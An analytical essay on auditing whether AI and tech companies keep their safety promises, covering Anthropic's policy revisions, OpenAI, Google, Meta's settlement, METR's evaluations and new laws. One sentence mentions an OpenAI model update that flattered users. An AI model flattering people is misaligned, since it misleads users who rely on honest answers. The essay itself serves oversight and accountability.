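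By May 2025 the exit was much wider. Anthropic now wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This exit nearly reverses the 2023 footnote. But the trigger for safeguards had become stricter, because Anthropic now had to show that a model was safely below a threshold and treat it as dangerous if it couldn't.

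Anthropic's promise to pause lasted until version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that version on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

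Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk, it must delay until it matches them.

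| Question | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A test warns that the model is near the next level | Anthropic cannot show that the model is safely below a threshold | A highly capable model, plus clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that competitors are safe |
| What must Anthropic do? | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready | Use equally strong interim safeguards, or else withdraw the model; pause training of equal or stronger models until security is ready | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or matches its competitors |
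| Who decides? | Management, with one officer responsible for compliance | The chief executive and that officer | The same two; the board and an outside trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| What suspends the duty? | An extreme emergency | A competitor's dangerous model without equivalent safeguards | Loss of the lead, or weak evidence about competitors |
| How can the text change? | Board approval after consulting the trust | The same | The same |

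The top row contains the most important change. In 2025, if Anthropic was unsure how dangerous a model was, it had to add safeguards. Under the 2026 text, if it is unsure how far ahead it is or how safe its competitors are, it has no duty to delay. Anthropic admits it will often lack this information. Neither duty applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which may well be the usual situation.

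If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, it must still publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also covered any doubling in the pace of progress that the company might "observe or expect" and that AI research plausibly explains. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Under the July text, meeting the threshold requires an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions and means the two conditional duties can apply, but it does not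 by itself require a pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics'

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the highest levels. It cited, for example, a RAND report that found the strictest security standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

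The company mentioned competition in its other explanations too. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, a company statement cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The rule shows what is right in this argument. Suppose a company would pay $1 billion to eliminate some risk. If it is the only developer near the danger, a pause might remove 80% of the risk, so v for the pause is $800 million. If three competitors keep going, the pause might remove only 10%, and v falls to $100 million. The company cares as much as before, but it would now refuse a pause costing $300 million unless the penalty for refusing was at least $200 million. Dropping a promise to pause unilaterally therefore doesn't prove that a company never cared about the danger.

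The old policy may also have discouraged honest assessment. If finding a model dangerous forces the company to stop work, the staff who assess the model will feel pressure to reach a different conclusion. They may write franker reports when less depends on their findings, but managers can then read a frank report and continue the work anyway.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, whose panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, which it called "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, so the panel was likely to be harsher than average. It still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

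The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's own text from 2023, in which the company had already considered competitors with dangerous models and rejected them as a reason to relax. In 2026 it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. It also said that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs", but might not be able to do the same at higher levels. So Anthropic kept the promises it found manageable and dropped the one it expected to be burdensome. An incentive-contingent company would do that, but so would a company that sincerely believed pausing alone was useless.

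To tell the two apart, the auditor can look for other measures that the same argument applies to. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can switch from Claude to a model with weaker safeguards, yet Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. That counts only slightly in the company's favour, because it had already found those protections affordable.

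The timing is also ambiguous. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Giving notice is more honest than breaking a promise at the last minute, and usually easier. It also means nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if that had required a large sacrifice. An auditor who treated the promise in 2024 as strong evidence of the company's values would have been relying on a promise that Anthropic had so far given up little to keep.

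The rewrite should lower an estimate that Anthropic would accept a large loss to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose a robust company had a 40% chance of making the change and an incentive-contingent one had an 80% chance. These numbers are guesses, but they allow for the argument about lone pauses. They give a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers a starting estimate of 25% to 14%.

### Comparing every version

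By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy, five of them that year. The auditor should compare the full texts, because a company's summary of its changes can leave out an important one.

For example, Anthropic (2026) describes its March 2025 policy changes on its website as minor and mentions a new commitment to reconsider its danger thresholds after every upgrade of its safeguards. In the longer changelog inside the policy, Anthropic also discloses that it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Someone who read only the website would have missed this. Two months after the revision, the company put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time.

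Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body it consults on the policy, the power to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The July revision made the policy looser in one way and stricter in another. Anthropic had promised to show the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

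The auditor should record the direction of each change but not simply add the changes up, because ten small improvements in reporting would not make up for losing a promise to pause, if that promise would have held.

### Competitors at OpenAI and weapons at Google

In April 2025, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on severe risks, that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions to any such change. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

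This exit is narrower than the one Anthropic had at about the same time. OpenAI can use it only after a competitor releases a system, whereas Anthropic could act when a competitor was about to cross a threshold. Still, the conditions may not restrain OpenAI much. Once a dangerous system is on the market, almost any single adjustment by another company will seem to add little to the overall risk. And if the competitor's safeguards scored 20 on some scale, OpenAI could cut its own from 80 to 21 and still be more protective. The least careful developer would then largely determine how careful the others had to be.

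Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", citing how it handles the level of assurance required of safeguards. A defender could answer that developers will be tempted to relax in this situation anyway, and that agreeing on conditions in advance is better, especially a duty to tell the public.

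In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI expects to revise the new document as its processes and legal requirements change. An auditor should mark which promises the law also requires, since a regulator may enforce those even if the company loses interest. The auditor should also compare versions of the Preparedness Framework, because its clauses may have changed even though OpenAI still calls it the foundation.

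Google's pledge on weapons had no exception for competition, but the company later removed it anyway. In 2018, after employees protested about a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it rewrote its AI principles and left out both promises. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote about global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

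Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that attitudes to military work had changed greatly among companies that once broadly prohibited it, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A test for revisions

For each revision, the auditor should ask what had changed in the preceding months. The company may have learned more about the danger or about whether a safeguard works. Or a competitor may have acted, a customer offered a contract, or a deadline drawn near. It is best to list these events before reading the company's explanation, which will emphasize some of them over others.

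Timing alone proves little because AI companies are always launching things. If competitors release an important model once every three weeks on average, at random times, the chance of at least one release in the 30 days before any given revision is

1 − e^(−30/21) ≈ 76%.

A closer link is more persuasive, such as a deadline that the company would have missed under the old wording. Even then, an innocent explanation often fits too:

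| Revision | Explanation from evidence or experience | Explanation from business or politics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests models every six months instead of every three (October 2024) | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests | It had just missed the three-month limit by three days |
| Google drops its weapons pledge (February 2025) | Democracies may need the technology for their security | Military contracts and competition |
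| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | Misuse by many users was a greater danger than theft by a few employees | It released its first model under the standard about a week later |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone (February 2026) | A lone pause might not reduce the risk | Competitors were advancing and the next safeguards looked expensive |

When both explanations fit about equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the revision should barely change the auditor's estimate. Internal drafts can help show which explanation is more likely. The deadline explains little of the change if Anthropic's security staff proposed the narrower insider rule long before anyone had set a launch date, but nearly all of it if the launch team asked for the rule after learning that the company couldn't meet the old standard.

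Anthropic said that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results didn't prove that the risk was high, but they gave no reason to worry less. New evidence about the danger therefore can't explain why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Doubts about what one company could achieve might explain it, and so might competition, which Anthropic openly cited.

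Companies deserve some credit for admitting small failures. Anthropic itself disclosed the tests that were three days late, along with other shortcomings under its first policy. If auditors punish every such admission, companies will learn to write promises so vague that no one can show they were broken.

### Whether wording predicts conduct

OpenAI's mission statement is an example of how little readers may learn from a single word. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the statements in the company's tax filings. In the filing for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it was only to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

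In this case the test for revisions suggests a financial motive. By late 2024, investors had provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI said that the new wording served the same goal, and it still discusses safety in its online description of its mission.

The word "safely" in OpenAI's public filings predicted the company's conduct poorly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and in August it released GPT-5, which flattered them much less. Its most recent public filing at the time of each release still contained the word.

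Wording can matter more when another rule depends on it. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies the accountability of non-profits, describes OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California attorney general. Under the agreement, a safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation has powers that could include halting a release. The for-profit company's board must consider only the mission, and not finances, on questions of safety and security. Ebrahim objects that it is hard to hold the directors to account when the mission doesn't mention safety, and that all but one of them sit on the foundation's board as well. The committee's powers still matter more to an auditor than the mission's wording, provided that the committee uses them.

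### Promises kept at a cost

An audit that recorded only weakened promises would be as one-sided as a company's own list of achievements. For each promise a company kept, the auditor should ask what the company lost by keeping it, what it gained in reputation or sales, and how much the case indicates about its other promises.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks like the most expensive example. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatens its business with the military and military contractors. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that an appeals court had upheld the designation two to one and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law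 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's conduct after the designation is better evidence than its first refusal. When the company first refused, its managers may have expected the government to compromise. They went to court after the government had imposed the penalty, when they knew much more about the restrictions' consequences for the company.

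Giving way would also have angered customers and employees who admired the refusal. To put a lower limit on v, an auditor would need the value of the government and contractor sales that Anthropic lost, minus the value of whatever business and recruits the dispute brought in. The restrictions were also narrow, since Anthropic was willing to do other military work, but it has so far refused these two uses despite pressure from a hostile government.

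Anthropic's training delay is harder to judge because it has only just begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The July policy doesn't appear to have required it, unless Anthropic believed one of the two conditional duties applied. But the company had also written that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

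The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length. But this figure measures the benefit to the world, and the cost to Anthropic could be much larger or smaller. If the model reaches customers six weeks late, the company loses the extra revenue it would have earned in that time. If the team can catch up through smaller experiments, which are continuing, the company may lose very little.

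Anthropic could also gain from the delay. Better security protects its most valuable property from thieves, and a reputation for caution may help it as it prepares to sell shares to the public. The auditor would learn the most if a competitor released a clearly better model in December. If Anthropic still waited until January, the auditor would have evidence that it kept a promise under pressure, but would give the announcement little weight if Anthropic started early.

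The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point improvement.

The model did lose ability, but Moonshot may not have lost many sales. Most customers don't need a model that attacks computers, although security firms that test their clients' defences might. Moonshot also gained a reputation for restraint just before it let anyone download the model, when critics would have been most worried about misuse. An auditor should ask how the company obtained the higher score. If Moonshot trained a comparable version on the full data, it could also measure how much the removal affected ordinary programming, which would better indicate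 lost sales.

Moonshot can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, so it can't undo the improvement in them if it changes its mind. Users still could, by training the model on the missing material themselves. Moonshot will decide separately whether to keep the same restraint in its next version, and doing so may cost it more sales if a competitor wins customers with a model that is better at security work.

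It is hard to generalize from any of these cases to other promises, because a company can care a great deal about one harm and little about another. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms over surveillance and autonomous weapons in the same year that it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether it would keep its protections against biological misuse if they became expensive. The refusal is some evidence that the company is generally willing to accept losses for its principles, but it is much weaker evidence than seeing the company keep those protections when they are expensive. If the refusal had a probability of 0.6 for a company that would keep them and 0.4 for one that wouldn't, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and a starting estimate of 25% would rise to 33%. Direct evidence would raise it to 60%, as in the earlier example.

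## Who audits, who pays and what access the auditor needs

The methods described so far depend on the auditor wanting to report accurately. But an auditor whom the company can replace next year has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in the company's favor. The AI companies that agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026 will apparently do the hiring themselves.

### An experiment with auditors

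The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify a firm that files inaccurate reports. Still, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and plants, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200–300, which was often less than the measurements would have cost.

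Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. Half kept the ordinary system. For the other half, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. A technical agency then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

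Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings fell just below it. The reforms cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more honestly under the reforms, which rewarded honest reporting.

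Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. Accurate reports might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The problem isn't confined to Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

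Auditing a company's commitment to safety is harder than measuring smoke. No technician can check in a fortnight whether a company would keep a safeguard if it cost 2% of revenue. But most of the ingredients of that judgement can be checked, including the cost measured in an A/B test, the grading of chatbot transcripts and the completeness of a list of rejected proposals. A second auditor could repeat a random fifth of this work. If the first auditor had distorted k findings, and repeating a finding always exposed the distortion, the chance of catching at least one would be

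1 − 0.8^k.

That is 67% for five distorted findings but only 20% for one. So the second auditor should always recheck the few findings the verdict depends on, and choose the others to recheck at random.

### The judgment against Meta

The consent judgment that ended the states' case against Meta in August 2026 gives an auditor much more access than outsiders usually get. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the auditor. The auditor can question staff and examine systems, raw data, internal documents and communications where the audit requires it, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's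 other recommendations are not binding.

Meta pays for the audits and says they will take place every year for five years (Meta, 2026). The public will get summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

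This arrangement fixes part of the problem Duflo and colleagues found, because Meta can't simply choose the most lenient firm. But Meta can veto candidates, and the auditor still knows who pays. The committee could add a safeguard by having another firm repeat some of the tests without warning.

The auditor may be the most important term of the Meta deal. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that New Mexico had failed to get one in the court order it won against Meta earlier that month. If Meta later complies better in the other states than in New Mexico, the auditor could be one reason, although the terms differ in other ways too.

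The judgment leaves out several things that an auditor of Meta's commitment to safety would want to examine. Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that it doesn't address infinite scroll, the design that keeps loading new posts. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Teenagers or their parents will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised, but Meta can keep using its recommendation system for those who don't. The auditor's job is to test compliance with the terms, so it may have no authority to ask what else Meta's staff proposed and managers refused.

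### Terms that depend on competitors

Some of the protections will be stronger if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar ones. The table uses Meta's figures.

| Term | If competitors don't join | If YouTube and TikTok both join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Duration of the limit and the block | Five years | Ten years |
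| Duration of most other terms | Ten years | Ten years |
| Annual audits | Five years | Five years |
| Meta's total payment | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Parents can lift the daily limit and the night block. The tighter daily limit matters less than it seems to. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, but one who splits their time equally between the two apps could still spend two hours a day on them.

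The last $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on YouTube and TikTok, half on each. To release its half, each company would have to adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and pay a matching sum. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap as a competitor, but Meta's announcement mentions only YouTube and TikTok. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a total of up to $17 billion. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives about $18 billion, probably a larger figure because it includes a separate agreement with Texas.

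Meta is urging its competitors to join even though it would then owe $5.3 billion more. It says that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. That is a good safety argument, but the same shift also hurts Meta's business. If only Meta's apps have a limit, teenagers go to TikTok, so the cost of keeping the limit (c) is higher than if every company had the same one. Calvert (2026) makes this point in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. He adds that the terms may tempt Google and TikTok to settle to avoid being sued, and mentions the criticism that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation".

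### What a law changes

The judgment requires Meta to hide the number of likes from teenagers by default. Meta had tested hiding likes in 2019 and then made it optional. In the rule c ≤ v + p, the judgment raises the outside penalty (p) but leaves Meta's own concern (v) unchanged. When the judgment expires, Meta will have the same reasons to drop this default as it once had for refusing to adopt it.

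The judgment probably hasn't changed the cost much either. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta still makes nearly all its money from advertising, and that it sells young people's attention. The group campaigns against this kind of advertising, but its description of Meta's revenue is fair.

An auditor will therefore learn little about v from Meta's compliance, and more from what Meta does beyond the terms. The terms apply only in the participating American states and territories, so an auditor could check whether Meta introduces the same night block in countries where no court or government is asking for it.

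The five years end in about 2031, which will create a natural experiment with a date known in advance. If competitors haven't joined, Meta will be free to drop the daily limit and the night block. But the annual audits end at about the same time, so the states should arrange now for Meta to keep the data and a comparison group.

Once the audits end, Meta could have less reason to keep the ten-year terms, even though the law stays the same. Suppose a breach would cost Meta $100 million if the states discovered it. If an auditor has an 80% chance of finding it, the expected penalty is $80 million. Without an auditor, the chance might be 20% and the expected penalty $20 million. A company that cared only about money would keep a $50 million protection during the five years of audits, then quietly weaken it.

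A temporary law can have a lasting effect. After five years, Meta will know how much a night block costs, and if that is less than its managers feared, it may keep the block without valuing teenagers' sleep any more than before.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Europe has the most extensive system of compulsory audits for online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. They also check whether it has kept any commitments it made under the act's codes of conduct. These voluntary commitments therefore have some legal force, but only while the company remains a signatory. Twitter left the EU's disinformation code in 2023, before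 that code was brought under the act.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system. The act forbids fees that depend on the result, and an auditor can't sell the platform related consulting services in the year before or after the audit. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's limit was three years, and its auditors still filed false reports.

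The risk of being contradicted probably keeps European auditors more honest. The European Commission can investigate a platform itself and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Approved researchers can also request a platform's internal data through a national regulator, under rules that took effect in October 2025. If these researchers studied the same risks as the auditors, they could do some of the work that the technical agency did in Gujarat.

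An auditor studying persistence can use these audits because platforms must publish the reports, with confidential passages removed. If an audit opinion isn't fully positive, the platform must respond within a month and justify any recommendation it won't follow. These responses form a partial public list of rejected safety measures, sometimes with reasons. The audits assess only whether a platform complies with the act that year, not whether it intends to drop a measure as soon as the law allows.

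### METR's access to Anthropic

AI developers have no comparable general duty to let auditors in, so most access depends on agreements. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has negotiated some of the best agreements. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no control over what it wrote. METR said that nothing they withheld was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

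Its next study of Anthropic went deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

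METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Safety and commercial interest are both plausible motives, and either would lead the company to redact roughly the same material.

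METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. If METR had not had that right, Anthropic could have removed the most worrying evidence and left a report that looked complete.

Access also changed what METR concluded about an earlier document. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. METR agreed with Anthropic in its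 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

METR's willingness to publish this criticism is a good sign. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of how people used the model. METR took no payment for the autumn study. It says that donations fund its work, but that AI companies have also given it access to their models and free use of them.

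An auditor can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. A group that specialises in studying these companies from the inside needs them to invite it back, and may soften its criticism for that reason even if they never pay it. A rule guaranteeing access for several years, regardless of the first report's findings, would help more than a ban on fees.

METR's study of Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders see sensitive data for weeks. An auditor's request for records of rejected safety measures would be no more intrusive. The study was about the pace of Anthropic's research, so it doesn't show whether the company would keep a safeguard that cost it money.

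| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's ordinary system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat's reformed system | Random assignment | A central fund | The plant and the regulator |
| Meta judgment | Meta and the states together | Meta | Meta and the states |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The platform and regulators |
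| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | METR and Anthropic |

The last column shows a weakness in the Anthropic arrangement. No regulator received the redacted evidence as part of the agreement, so nobody else could check METR's reading of it. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. To allow a check while keeping its secrets, Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the material on its premises and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions.

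### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on staff who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

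The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts may overlap, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share a document without permission. To judge whether OpenAI was punishing candour, an auditor would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what their instructions allowed, and whether OpenAI had fired people in other departments for similar breaches. If OpenAI had only warned a salesperson who sent equally sensitive information to a customer, its explanation would look much weaker.

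Whoever is right, other employees have seen that contact with an evaluator can become part of a dispute over someone's job. Before the first interview, an auditor should get the company to state in writing what staff may disclose and to promise, also in writing, not to punish them for disclosing it. The auditor should choose whom to interview and meet them without managers or company lawyers present. Former employees may need a written release from their confidentiality agreements.

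### When a published policy becomes enforceable

Until recently, an AI company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) changed this in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

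The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered in full, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. For larger companies, the fine alone will rarely exceed the cost of a serious safeguard, though a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and might force the company to disclose documents.

SB 53 penalises a company that secretly breaks a promise in its framework, but still allows it to weaken the framework openly. The company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, which gives an auditor a dated explanation to compare with internal records. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the complete version for five years.

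The auditor should check which of a company's documents the law covers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a framework to meet legal requirements, separate from their voluntary policies. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not be enforceable under SB 53, even if it is the promise the company advertises most.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the protection would not clearly cover a researcher who took the same concern to an auditor first.

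The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a risk framework, follow it, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy and explain each update. They also agree to outside evaluations of their models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to it.

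Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the act up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, enough to change decisions about expensive safeguards.

A company can also revise its framework in Europe, but the framework must still meet the act's requirements. If the company dropped a safeguard it needed to keep a serious risk acceptable, the Commission could act even if the company had announced the change and explained it well. Nobody knows exactly what the act requires in practice, because the duties are broad and the power to fine is only a few months old. Until the Commission has decided some cases, an auditor should describe a safeguard as legally protected only if the law or an official decision clearly requires it.

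### What to ask for

An auditor needs different records for each kind of evidence. This is the minimum:

| Evidence | Access needed | What the auditor can say if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | Public records of similar promises | Does not arise |
| Cost of the measure | Full results of A/B tests and long-running comparison groups | The cost is unknown, so keeping the measure is weak evidence of robustness |
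| Behaviour before and after a change in incentives | Dated log of product changes; random samples from both periods, to grade under the same rules | Harm rose or fell, but the cause is uncertain |
| Repeated tests of a chatbot | Old and new versions, their instructions, and anonymised real conversations | The result applies to staged conversations only |
| Rejected safety measures | All proposals from a fixed period, cost forecasts, launch decisions, and interviews with staff the auditor chooses | The audit sets no upper limit on v, and a short list of refusals earns no credit |
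| Published policies | Every version, internal drafts, and records of exceptions | The wording permits certain exits, but the reasons for revisions are uncertain |
| Independence of the audit | The contract, the fee, and the right to say what the company withheld | No verdict; the auditor should turn down the work |

The company has good reasons to refuse some requests. Real conversations contain private information, some documents are confidential legal advice, and details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. An auditor who treats every refusal as evidence of guilt will misjudge many careful companies.

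A company's refusal to hand over its experiment results is still some evidence that it would drop a safety measure that cost it money. Suppose 40% of companies that would keep the measure refuse, compared with 60% of those that wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.67, which lowers a starting estimate of 25% that the company would keep the measure to 18%. The 40% and 60% are guesses, and an auditor who can't defend them should leave the estimate at 25% and report that the company withheld the results.

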